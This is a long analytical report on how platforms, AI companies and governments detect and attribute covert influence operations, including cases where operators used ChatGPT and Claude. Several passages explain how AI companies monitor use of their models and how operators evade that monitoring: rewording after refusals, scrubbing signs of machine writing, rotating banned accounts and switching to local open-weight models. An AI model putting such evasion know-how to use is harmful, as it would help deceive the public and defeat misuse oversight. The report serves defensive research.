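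The case still suggests that private signals can help. Two or three posts per account are far too few for the public methods in earlier sections, which often require at least ten items. X probably recognised the accounts by how they were created or operated, though it hasn't said so, and the shared hashtag may have helped.

The case also shows how much outsiders depend on leads. In June, Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) quoted Linvill saying his team hadn't found much Chinese activity on the subject. Clemson's archive apparently already contained the posts, but until X published the screenshots, nobody had a reason to search for that hashtag.

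### What outsiders have lost

X, formerly Twitter, used to publish its evidence of influence campaigns. It says that by early 2022 it had released 37 datasets from 17 countries, with more than 200 million posts. It then stopped public releases and shared data only with a group of approved researchers. On 26 October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company, it gave them six more datasets, which covered Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the US midterm elections.

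DiResta's team and the Digital Forensic Research Lab published their analysis within a week. Of the networks' 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) had no likes. Outside researchers can't do the same analysis for X's 200,000 accounts because X hasn't released their posts.

The old public archive is still available, with some identifying details disguised for accounts that had fewer than 5,000 followers. It is becoming less useful for testing detectors because public releases ended months before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so its campaigns date from before language models became a common tool for operators.

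Researchers have also lost routine access to ordinary posts, which they need for comparison. Twitter withdrew its free research access in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, the search tool Graphika had used to investigate PeaceData (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

Many of the people who did this work are gone too. The Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024, before it closed under what DiResta describes as political pressure. Lesser (2025), an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, reports that the US government has dismantled the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, shut the State Department's Global Engagement Center and effectively dismantled the intelligence agencies' centre on foreign influence. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists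 article *Countering foreign influence on elections and democracy requires more—not less—research*, the Defense Department also cancelled its Minerva research programme. The first lead on PeaceData came from the FBI, so these cuts may reduce the number of investigations as well as investigators.

Supporters of the closures argue that some of these bodies helped to censor Americans. Sarah Rogers, a State Department official, accused the Global Engagement Center of "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. DiResta, who helped run the partnership Rogers was criticising, replies that the center sent it 15 relevant tips and did not ask for anything to be removed in any of them. She says the partnership thought nine were worth passing to a platform. DiResta has an obvious stake in the dispute, but she links to the full documents.

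### What outsiders have gained

In late 2025, X began showing the country where it believes an account is based. The label can be wrong for people who travel or use privacy services, but it gives outsiders a rough version of information that only the platform used to have.

The larger change is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to give researchers data. Researchers can request posts and other public data directly from the platform. For private data, they apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence, funding and data security and then requests the data for them. This second route has been available since October 2025, for research on risks to society such as threats to elections.

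In principle, researchers could request data through a regulator to study how well device or login records expose campaigns. But a platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if disclosure would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. Platforms have an obvious reason to object on those grounds to sharing records that reveal how they catch fake accounts, and these records also contain personal information about genuine users.

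There is also disagreement about what counts as data. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that the law never defines "data" and argues that platforms use this gap to offer only aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. Totals would be nearly useless for detecting coordination, because the methods compare individual accounts. Knowing that a platform removed 5,000 accounts from one country, for example, doesn't show which of them posted the same link.

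Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, reports that the European Commission added Reddit and ChatGPT to its list of very large services in August 2026. Researchers could therefore gain a legal route to data from Reddit, which hosted the Zurich experiment. The large services must also publish yearly risk assessments and independent audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe a public library where people can search these documents with an AI assistant. The documents can help outsiders judge a company's safeguards, but they don't provide account-level evidence.

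X has been slow to comply. In December 2025, the Commission fined it €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that on 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's compliance plan and gave it six months to carry it out. Researchers will therefore have to wait until about mid-January 2027 to see whether access has improved.

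## What can AI companies see when operators use their models?

A social media platform can examine a persona only after its account exists, but the company whose language model writes the persona's posts can often see the work earlier, because the operator has to request the text first. The AI company's records include the request, the drafts the operator rejected and sometimes the purpose of the operation. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company, which makes the Claude models, is "upstream" of social media platforms and may catch an operation while its operators are still setting it up.

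Operators also use chatbots for office work. They paste in a manager's instructions, ask for translations and have the model polish reports to their superiors. One Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic had Claude write employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, then used it to help decide which staff to dismiss. Users working for three Iranian state institutions disguised their location with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, but in their conversations with Claude they repeatedly named their institutions, locations and roles, which an operator has no reason to type into a fake Facebook account.

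### From a suspicious customer to a public post

An AI company first needs a reason to suspect one customer among millions. A request for a comment about electricity prices is harmless by itself, so the company has to screen more than single requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) mentions classifiers that check users' requests and Claude's answers. Anthropic also used Clio and hierarchical summarisation, which condense large numbers of conversations so that analysts can look for patterns of misuse across them.

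Anthropic found two of the nine influence operations in its 2026 report through outside tips, one from OpenAI about activity in Kenya and one from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. It credits its own investigations or "internal detections" with finding the other seven. In the older cases, such as PeaceData, no automated detector clearly supplied the first lead. That may be changing, but Anthropic doesn't say whether software or a person first noticed the accounts in its seven cases.

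Investigators then read the customer's history and search the public internet for text that the model produced. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes exact matches between ChatGPT's drafts and posts by seemingly unconnected accounts, in a Russian operation OpenAI calls "Fish Food". Dates can also help link a user to published text. In a campaign defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina, a Russian-speaking user edited an article on 26 October 2025 that appeared the next day under the name of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist.

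OpenAI doesn't describe its search software, but a simple method, comparing runs of five consecutive words, shows why small edits rarely hide a match. A 25-word draft contains 21 overlapping runs. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them and leaves 16, and unrelated posts would almost never share 16 runs. Deleting punctuation alters none if the program ignores it. Rewording the whole draft with another model could alter nearly all of them, so the method finds lightly edited text but not paraphrases.

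For slow campaigns, the main advantage is that AI companies can link personas that don't resemble each other. If one customer asked for all 1,040 posts in the earlier example, each post matches a draft in that customer's history, however differently the twenty personas write. One post is enough to link a persona to the rest, whereas Silva and colleagues' method needed at least ten different items per account.

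Operators may also generate posts in bulk and publish them slowly. The Kenyan user asked Claude for batches of 50 tweets and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. If personas had posted one batch over a year, the platform would have seen about one tweet a week, but Anthropic would still have seen a single request for all 50.

The hard part is noticing the customer. Twenty short posts a week is fewer than many marketing employees produce, and the Kenyan user used the same process for retail brands. Matching also fails if the posts are in private groups or have already been deleted.

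Once investigators have matched a few accounts to a model's output, they can use ordinary methods to look for others. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a campaign called "Tech and Tariffs". OpenAI matched text from ChatGPT to several of the campaign's X accounts. It also found accounts whose owners falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. None of these appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, but they repeatedly amplified accounts that had.

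Accounts from both groups had also quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours of each other. OpenAI checked every account that had quoted it, and all appeared inauthentic. They were created in late 2025 and had few posts and few or no followers. The shared tweet was useful evidence only because OpenAI already knew some of the accounts. OpenAI had a stake in the case, since the accounts were attacking its product. X appears to have suspended them independently.

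### An account with fifteen posts

OpenAI's February report also contains the best public example of a nearly silent account. The company banned a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who was editing status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party and other targets. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and it refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to edit a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

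In the status report, the user listed a hashtag that translates as "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for it and found small numbers of posts on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv, beginning in late October. One X account used the hashtag on 19 November, when it posted six times. Its only earlier activity was nine replies between 13 and 17 January, all to one tweet by Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li. The two periods of activity were 306 days apart.

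Little about this account would have stood out in public data. It had too few posts for most of the methods described earlier, and its silence was far longer than the time windows researchers have tested. It had insulted a Chinese dissident in January and a Japanese politician in November, and an outside observer would have had no reason to connect the two. OpenAI could connect them because the ChatGPT user had described attacks on both.

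The link is weaker than a text match, because the posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models and anyone could have copied the hashtag. Other evidence supports the link. Accounts using the hashtag shared the same memes, and many of them dated from late October. In November, operators apparently switched to a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag, and one YouTube channel put both versions on copies of the same video.

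The user also claimed, among other things, that the wider effort had 300 operators in one province, was active on more than 300 foreign platforms and used over 100 tactics. OpenAI couldn't confirm most of this. Employees have reasons to exaggerate to their superiors. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that in a later Russian case, OpenAI found operators taking credit for events they hadn't caused. Internal reports are therefore better as leads than as proof. A claim such as "we launched this hashtag" is useful because investigators can check it.

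Some claims also explain why investigators can't find certain accounts. The user wrote that platforms had removed almost 200 of the Takaichi campaign's accounts within days. OpenAI's search in November could only find what remained.

### Plans for patience

The June report includes evidence that operators want their accounts to last. The users behind the data-centre posts were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They used ChatGPT to edit work reports that listed credible, persistent accounts among their aims. One report on Facebook recommended giving personas believable daily lives, keeping backup accounts, and separating accounts enough to keep the platform from noticing coordination.

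The team's results on X were different, since X suspended the accounts in the team's screenshots after two or three posts each. The Facebook plan may have worked better, but OpenAI reports no evidence either way. A plan for patient personas is therefore not evidence that they exist.

Anthropic's 2025 report describes a commercial service that apparently maintained its personas over time, running more than 100 accounts on Facebook and X for clients in several countries. Claude kept each persona's politics consistent and decided whether it should like, share, comment on or ignore each post. The operator aimed for sustained engagement and moderate political views instead of viral posts, and none of the content went viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* uses the case to argue that the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads, is poorly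 suited to such campaigns.

The accounts were persistent but probably not quiet. They engaged with tens of thousands of genuine accounts, which implies an average of well over a hundred per persona. Anthropic doesn't say how long the service ran or how often each persona acted. Anthropic could see, as a platform could not, that one customer was asking for decisions on behalf of all the personas, even though they had different opinions and served different clients.

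### Articles in other people's outlets

Several recent cases relied more on articles than on accounts. OpenAI's "No Bell" investigation began with a lead from Meta. Someone, probably in Russia, used ChatGPT to write articles and social media posts about African politics, mostly in English, and sometimes pasted in a manager's instructions and corrections in Russian. One article proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize, explicitly to annoy Donald Trump's team, and OpenAI named the operation after this proposal.

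Meta removed the operation's Facebook Pages, the largest of which had about 3,000 followers. The operation's articles did better because African news sites published them. Many carried the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under his name but no trace of him in Norway's research database or the university's library. His portrait matched a photograph of a St Petersburg law student on an old Russian networking site.

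An editor could have made the same checks in minutes. But they show only that Godsin is invented, and a writer might use a false name for many reasons. The ChatGPT records also show that someone was editing the articles under a Russian-speaking manager.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a case that began with a few generated posts promoting the International Burke Institute. The institute claimed to be an expert community based in Israel and published an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. With OpenAI's help, Meta found 24 Facebook accounts and Pages belonging to an invented think tank that appears to be the same one. The articles on the institute's website didn't come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI checked 36 credited to supposed experts, and 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some with the wrong author.

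Fortune (2026) found that one expert listed on the institute's site hadn't known it was using her name, and that others had died before the institute existed. Archived copies of the site showed no publications before October 2025, eight months after the site was registered. The institute rejects the claim that it isn't a legitimate think tank. A few real people in Israel may have represented it at conferences, but OpenAI couldn't establish their relationship to the operators in Russia.

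OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* exposed two more operations in October 2026. "Bogus Bylines", run from Iran, used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that one of the seven, Ervin B. Hoskins, appeared in a small Florida newspaper, on the American site Daily Kos and in Middle East Monitor. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and draft the pitches to editors.

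The campaign was slow. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), the articles date from July 2025 to October 2026. Each invented journalist averaged about one article a month, although the pace rose after war broke out between the United States and Iran. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew little attention. One of the outlets that ran the articles had nearly two million Facebook followers.

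Some clues were public, but someone had to look up the author to find them. X's label linked the account of Hoskins, supposedly an American, to an Android app from West Asia, and Instagram placed his account there in Iran. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) points out that the byline Michael Harrison had already surfaced in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. NPR cites an NBC News count of at least 21 articles by four of the invented writers in Middle East Monitor alone. Daily Kos replied that Hoskins had posted in its community section, where staff don't review posts before publication.

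### Employees who don't know their employer

In the other October case, "Dark Clark", Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they apparently controlled the centre through an invented identity and recruited local researchers without mentioning Russia. OpenAI concluded that the researchers worked in good faith and produced most of the centre's original content themselves. It called the centre the most complex front it had disrupted in two and a half years.

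PeaceData had also hired unwitting writers, but its staff page showed artificial faces, whereas the Social Research Center's researchers were real. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and those reports exposed the operation. Among other things, the operators claimed to have impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis.

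A Peruvian outlet had reported one such event, and a Polish news report about it led a far-right member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera. From public evidence alone, this would have looked like a school's poor judgement and a politician's reaction to it. Only the internal report connected the event and the proposal to an operator.

Account-based detectors look for accounts that share something, and articles and employees break most of the connections they rely on.

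| Evidence | Fake account | Article under an invented byline | Work by an unwitting employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device and login | The operator's | The outlet's | The employee's own |
| Writing style | The operator's or a model's | A mixture of the operator, a model and an editor | The employee's own |
| Who shares the content | Often other fake accounts | Mostly the outlet's readers | The employee's real contacts |
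| Where a link to the operator may remain | The platform's records | The editor's inbox, payments, the author's biography | The recruiter's messages and payments |

A perfect detector of fake accounts would not flag the employee, whose account is real, and a detector of machine writing, even a perfect one, would not flag most of the Social Research Center's work, because people wrote it. Comparing the articles by meaning would group them with those of sincere commentators. The remaining evidence is in private correspondence, which platforms may not hold. The operator's request to a chatbot is one of the few places where the whole arrangement may appear in writing.

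Private conversations are also hard to see from outside. In another case from Anthropic's 2026 report, operators linked to an Iranian opposition group copied a real activist's Telegram account. They had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, then used it to hold live conversations with his contacts in Iran, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an imitation. Looking for accounts that act together in public would not have connected those conversations, but Anthropic had records of the instructions to imitate him.

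### Hiding signs of machine writing

Many readers take long dashes as a sign of AI, so operators remove them. OpenAI found a "No Bell" article on a Ghanaian website with garbled sentences where someone had removed the dashes. The user also told ChatGPT to avoid dashes and write like a human journalist. The Burke Institute's operators asked ChatGPT to hide linguistic signs that they were Russian, and the user in the Central African Republic pressed Claude to drop its usual formatting habits.

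These changes may help operators get past readers and machine-text detectors, but they do little to prevent matching, because most of each sentence stays the same. The requests also add to the evidence in the account that makes them. Many honest customers dislike the dashes too, so a request to remove them is weak evidence unless investigators also find a manager's instructions or an invented author's biography.

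The edits also fail when the text has another source. An article about Germany on the Burke Institute's website, which OpenAI's models hadn't written, called the country's governing parties "the Svetofor coalition". Svetofor is Russian for "traffic light", the coalition's nickname, and a machine translator had apparently left the word untranslated.

### When the work happens elsewhere

An AI company sees only what reaches its own models. The "No Bell" user asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a returning Russian operation that used other companies' tools to make videos. OpenAI also linked the operation in Anthropic's 2025 report to the people behind one of its own cases, "A2Z", in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic has since found signs of the Russian organisation Politology in the Central African Republic,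 and OpenAI has found signs of it in Latin America. Each company may therefore see a different part of the same operator's work, so tips between them matter as much as either company's own screening.

Sharing can't help when operators run open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them, on their own computers. These operators send no prompts to any company, so there are no drafts to match and no account to ban. The Chinese user claimed that teams in their province had tried two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI couldn't confirm the claim, but the Takaichi posts it found didn't seem to come from its own models.

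OpenAI learned of that campaign only because one employee used ChatGPT to plan it and edit a report. The most useful evidence came from office work, which an operator could do on a local model, where OpenAI would not see it. The cases in these reports therefore probably overrepresent operators who use American models carelessly.

Refusing a request doesn't necessarily stop an operation either. The Takaichi campaign went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it. When Claude refused to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. In Malaysia, operators of about 1,000 fake X accounts negotiated milder wording after Claude refused some of their requests. Operators can also get around bans by switching accounts. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fabricated news.

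Refusals and bans still make campaigns harder to run, and a model that helped with everything just to keep its maker informed would be hard to defend. But when an operator moves to another model after a refusal, the company can no longer see what they do. Companies therefore face the same choice as platforms deciding whether to remove personas or leave them online while they investigate.

Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its examples as the most notable and novel rather than typical. OpenAI didn't name the outlets that had run the Iranian articles, so journalists had to identify them. Outsiders can check public evidence, such as a post or a byline, but not the prompt it was matched to. The reports cover accounts the companies judged guilty, not those they cleared or missed, so they contain too little information to calculate precision or recall.

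### The privacy objection

The same access covers every other customer. People ask chatbots about illnesses, legal trouble and unpublished work, and many wouldn't expect a stranger to read the conversation. False alarms would probably outnumber operators here too. If a company has 100 million users and its classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000, staff reviewing the flagged conversations would read those of about 10,000 innocent people.

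The mistakes may also affect people with good reasons to hide. An Iranian exile who writes political articles under a pseudonym might prompt in Persian, connect through a VPN and ask for fluent English and a pitch to an editor. The "Bogus Bylines" operators did all of this. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities where appropriate, so a wrong judgement could harm someone more than losing their account would.

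The companies reply that they judge requests in context. OpenAI acknowledges a "gray zone" of prompts, such as translations or edits to code, that could be innocent or abusive, and says it aims to disrupt threats without disrupting everyday users' work. Anthropic makes a similar point about tools with legitimate uses, and its summarising methods reduce the number of conversations people have to read. Its rules forbid covert influence work, which does real harm. The operators it caught were profiling dissidents inside Iran as well as writing posts.

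Summaries partly address the objection by limiting casual reading, but investigators still have to read suspect accounts closely to get the context they need. The reports would be more reassuring if they gave the number of accounts that staff had examined and cleared. Stricter monitoring would also make detection harder, because cautious exiles and careful operators would probably both switch to open-weight models, which they can run without any company reading their drafts.

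## How do investigators show that a group is covert, and who runs it?

Investigators who have linked a set of accounts still have to judge whether the group is covert. Suppose a detector flags twenty accounts that oppose a bridge toll as coordinated. They could be one operator's personas, members of a residents' association or local branches of a political party. If they are personas, investigators also have to work out who runs them and who pays for the work.

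### Coordinated, but is it covert?

Searches for coordination mostly find activity other than influence operations. *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook* (2025) used the usual technical methods and found mainly media groups sharing news, activists sharing memes, networks advertising gambling and scams, and large groups that advertisers had hijacked. Carnegie Mellon University gives the example of the news brand 7News, whose local accounts promote the same links and hashtags. They appear as a coordinated network, but anyone can see who runs them.

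Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, found 11 coordinated groups, with 541 accounts in total, in 4.5 million tweets from the start of the war in 2023. They checked 191 of the groups' widely shared posts and judged 12 to be misleading, concentrated in three groups. The other groups mostly engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. The misleading posts don't show that those three groups were covert, because people can sincerely spread false claims under their own names. Accurate posts don't rule out a covert operator either.

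In *Beyond Disinformation*, Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026) define covertness as a lack of disclosure that would let other users put an activity in context. They don't treat anonymity alone as covert. People under a repressive government may need to hide their names, and an anonymous account misrepresents itself only if it pretends to be somebody it isn't, as when an operator in another country posts as a nurse from Leeds.

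The best evidence of deception therefore contradicts something the accounts claim about themselves.

| What the accounts claim | Evidence against it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Their owners don't know each other | One device or one chatbot customer behind all of them | A family, or an agency with several clients |
| The owner lives in the country under discussion | Logins or X's location label point elsewhere | Travel, emigration or a privacy service |
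| The author is an independent expert | No trace at the named university; a copied portrait | A pen name |
| The supporters are volunteers | Payments from a party or a company | Paid staff who disclose it elsewhere |

Investigators usually can't observe intent, so Malkamäki and colleagues recommend accumulating evidence instead of relying on one indicator. Quiet personas leave little evidence. For example, an account with a cartoon avatar, no biography and one post a week may never claim to be anyone in particular. The only deception may be that one operator runs twenty such accounts, which public evidence can rarely prove.

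### Choosing whom to compare

Similarity between accounts means little unless investigators know how similar genuine people would be in the same situation. *Disinformation as Collaborative Work* describes the persistent challenge of distinguishing orchestrated operations from the spontaneous behaviour of an online crowd.

François, Barash and Kelly, in *Measuring coordinated vs. spontaneous activity in online social movements*, start from the idea that many accounts run by a few people will behave less diversely than the same number of independent people. They measure diversity in how accounts connect, when they post and what they discuss. They studied Venezuelan politics, the #DopingLeaks discussion and #ColumbianChemicals, a hoax about an explosion at an American chemical plant. In each case they found behaviour they judged to be fabricated on at least one measure. Because they judge diversity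 relative to another group, the result depends on which group they choose for comparison.

Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) examined that choice in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*. In an astroturfing campaign, participants pose as independent ordinary citizens. An earlier study had compared such campaigns with members of the US Congress, British MPs and academics. Schoch and colleagues object that staff often run politicians' accounts and that campaigns don't imitate politicians. For comparison, they instead picked users in the target country who posted about as often as the campaign's accounts, and a second group who had also used the same hashtags.

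In one study, researchers linked two accounts if they posted the same message within a minute of each other, or if they reposted the same message within a minute of each other at least ten times. This method caught more than 80% of the accounts in the Internet Research Agency's American campaign and about 1% of the comparison group. Across 33 campaigns, it caught an average of 74% of each campaign's accounts.

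They also tested a genuine movement, #allesindenArm, in which Germans encouraged each other to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Its supporters coordinated openly to some extent, but they posted identical messages at the same moment about as rarely as random users did, so the method would probably not flag a movement like this one. It would also miss a slow campaign whose personas never repeat each other, so passing the test is weak evidence that a group is genuine.

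### When a comparison group changed the conclusion

The clearest reversal concerns cooperation between governments. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied the campaigns Twitter had exposed and reported intentional, strategic interaction among thirteen states, with particular attention to Cuba with Venezuela and Russia with Iran.

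Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, repeated the investigation with genuine users who had discussed the same topics at the same time. To measure replies and reposts between countries, they gave each account a suspiciousness score:

(*S*ₓ ÷ *S*) × (*S*ₓ ÷ *P*)

*S*ₓ is the number of times the account replied to or reposted accounts from the other country's campaign, *S* is its total number of replies and reposts, and *P* is the number of original posts that the other country's accounts published. A quiet account that made 20 reposts, five of them from a campaign with 100 posts, would score 5/20 × 5/100, or 0.0125. A busy account that made 2,000 reposts, five of them from a campaign with 10,000 posts, would score 0.00000125, one ten-thousandth as much.

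They then checked whether campaign accounts tended to score higher than genuine users from the same two countries' conversations. They ran similar tests on shared links, hashtags, reposts and wording, 197 tests in all. Egypt and the UAE had seemed linked with Qatar when the researchers looked only at campaign accounts. When they compared those accounts with genuine users, the *p*-values were 0.49 for reposts and 0.44 for replies, so the links were no stronger than chance would often produce. None of the 197 tests found significant evidence of coordination. The lowest *p*-value among the nine that Pantè and colleagues list as possible cases was 0.39, and those nine include neither of Wang and colleagues' two featured pairs.

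This undermines the earlier claim, but it doesn't prove that no two states cooperated. The test compares whole groups, so five colluding accounts among several thousand would barely change the result. Pantè and colleagues also warn that choosing genuine users by hashtag can produce a comparison group that is too broad or too narrow.

### Three kinds of evidence about the operator

Attribution is a judgement about who runs a campaign, made with a stated level of confidence. Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, set out a framework that sorts the evidence by kind and by who holds it. Microsoft's *MTAC Attribution Model for Influence* (2024) draws on that framework, and Pamment, Heap and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, tested the framework on real Russian cases.

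| Evidence | Open to anyone | Held by companies | Held by governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Website ownership, IP addresses, business ties | Registration and login records | Intercepted communications, company records obtained by warrant |
| Behavioural | When accounts post, what they share, whom they follow | The same, plus private accounts and groups | The same, plus intelligence from human sources |
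| Contextual | Content, language, politics, who benefits | Suspected links to earlier takedowns | Secret assessments of another state's aims |

The framework also includes a legal and ethical assessment of whether to name anyone at all.

Outside researchers often name a culprit without seeing the strongest evidence. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 reports on influence operations, of which 19 made their own attribution, 26 cited someone else's, 10 added evidence to someone else's, and 4 made none. Several reports that name the same operator may therefore all depend on one platform's judgement.

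### What sparse activity does to each clue

Posting times are a clue that anyone can collect. Schoch and colleagues found that campaign accounts posted mostly during office hours, while genuine users were more active in the evening. Campaigns associated with Muslim-majority countries went quieter on Fridays, and others went quieter at weekends. These patterns suggest that paid staff ran the accounts and stopped posting when they finished work.

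Posting hours suggest a time zone, but many countries share each one. Moscow, for example, keeps the same time as Istanbul, Riyadh and Nairobi. The estimate is also rough when there are few posts. If ten posts fall at random within an eight-hour working day, their average time has a margin of error of about an hour and a half either way, which covers about three time zones. A year of weekly posts from twenty personas would reduce the margin to about nine minutes, but investigators would first need to know that the twenty belonged together. Software that schedules posts could also remove the pattern entirely.

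Language errors are a weaker clue than they used to be. Secondary Infektion's repeated errors helped Graphika link its stories, but a persona that writes 25 words a week has few chances to make a mistake, and a language model corrects most of them. Any remaining errors may reveal the operator's language, but that doesn't establish their nationality or employer.

Evidence from reused infrastructure depends less on how often personas post. If an operator registers two websites with the same details, that link can last after the posts stop. Pamment and Smith mention that the security company FireEye used site registration data and Iranian phone numbers to attribute a network to Iran. But a slow campaign that places articles in other people's outlets may own no website, and usually only the platform can see its accounts' phone numbers.

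Tracing payments can bring investigators closer to the sponsor, but a small campaign may buy no advertisements and spend very little on accounts. It may also pay freelance writers through an invented employer. The writers' bank records would then show a false name, and investigators would need a bank or the police to trace the money further.

Contextual evidence requires the least activity from a group, because a single article can reveal whose interests it serves. It is also the easiest to misread, because genuine supporters serve the same interests. Pamment and Smith found that 83% of the reports included an analysis of the political context, while only 15% included a check of who owned a website.

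### Evidence only a state can compel

Governments can order companies to hand over private records. In July 2024, the US Justice Department (2024) announced that it had searched 968 X accounts and seized two domain names that Russian actors had used to create a network of AI-assisted fake accounts. Many of the accounts used invented American identities. The department said that the state broadcaster RT had developed the network and that Russia's Federal Security Service, the FSB, had operated it.

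An outside researcher might have linked some of the accounts, but couldn't have forced X to give access to them. The department also published the affidavits, the sworn statements justifying the search and seizure, so readers could examine the investigators' reasoning, which platform takedown notices rarely allow. Agencies in the United States, Canada and the Netherlands described the network's technology so that platforms and researchers could recognise it elsewhere. X voluntarily suspended the remaining accounts.

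A warrant does not prove guilt, because a judge normally approves one without hearing from the accused, and the standard of proof is much lower than at a criminal trial. Warrants are also mostly limited to the country that issues them. American officials can compel an American platform to comply, but not a Russian broadcaster or an operator running a language model on a computer in Moscow.

Seized equipment can provide even more direct evidence. In a South Korean case, the names of the accounts the secret service used to influence the 2012 elections came from its agents' laptops. Schoch and colleagues included that case partly to check their method, because the list of accounts didn't depend on Twitter. Twitter might have found the other campaigns by looking for the same patterns that their method looks for.

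Governments often keep secret their evidence about covert groups and who runs them. The Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 US election is an unusually detailed exception. Officials still blacked out 46% of its section on influence operations, a larger share than in its chapters on hacking or decisions to prosecute.

### The hired firm in the middle

Identifying a campaign's operator may not identify its sponsor. Campaigns are usually outsourced, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Are we being manipulated?* (2026), and clients can buy them from private companies. Pamment and Smith examined a database of 520 platform takedowns, about two-thirds of which were attributed to someone. Public relations, marketing and communications firms were the largest category, accounting for 21% of the attributed cases, while governments accounted for only 7%.

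If a ministry hires an agency in another country, the working hours, language and devices all point to the agency. Only the contract, payments or private messages connect the agency to the ministry, and platforms may have none of these. In the "Dark Clark" case, not even the local researchers knew who employed them. A small campaign also leaves investigators fewer employees to question and fewer invoices to find.

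Thiele, Milzner and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation*, suggest a way to narrow down the sponsor without those records. They argue that a campaign's scale, the elaborateness of its content and its disguise reveal something about its sponsor's resources and what the sponsor has to lose. The model in *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation* compares the expected benefit of each type of campaign with its costs:

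expected value = *p*(success) × benefit − *p*(failure) × cost of failure − *p*(detection) × *p*(punishment) × cost of punishment − cost of the campaign

Suppose better disguise costs an extra €50,000 and cuts the chance of detection from 60% to 10%, and detection always brings punishment. A sponsor who would lose €40,000 if caught saves €20,000 on average, so the disguise isn't worth buying, but one who would lose €1 million saves €500,000. Elaborate disguise therefore suggests a sponsor with a lot to lose if caught.

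The Weizenbaum Institute contrasts accounts linked to the Chinese embassy in London, which posed as British users, with networks that flooded discussion of the Syrian civil war and made little attempt to hide. How hard a network tries to hide can suggest a type of sponsor, but many sponsors may fit the same type. This inference becomes less reliable as language models make convincing personas easier to produce, because sponsors with little to lose can then use them too.

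### Planted clues and stated confidence

Operators can also make a campaign look like someone else's. Posting hours and foreign phrases are easy to fake, and published research describes other campaigns' habits in enough detail to copy. Nimmo had this problem with the leaked trade documents in 2019, because someone else could have been imitating Secondary Infektion. The summary of *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation* recommends giving a campaign's structure more weight than its content, because content is often deliberately misleading.

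Investigators can also overcount clues. Suppose three clues are each ten times as common in campaigns run from one country as in other campaigns. If the clues are independent, together they multiply the odds that a campaign comes from that country by 1,000. But if one person could have planted all three in an afternoon, they are worth little more than a single clue. A false trail is also easier to maintain in a sparse campaign, because an impostor who posts a dozen times has far fewer chances to make a mistake than one who posts every day for years.

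When investigators state their confidence in a judgement, readers know how far to trust it. In their worked examples, Pamment and Smith rate their confidence in each kind of evidence as high, medium or low. In one, a journalist traces several accounts to a public relations company's web domain. They rate the evidence of who owns the domain as high, but the accounts' behaviour and the political context as only medium.

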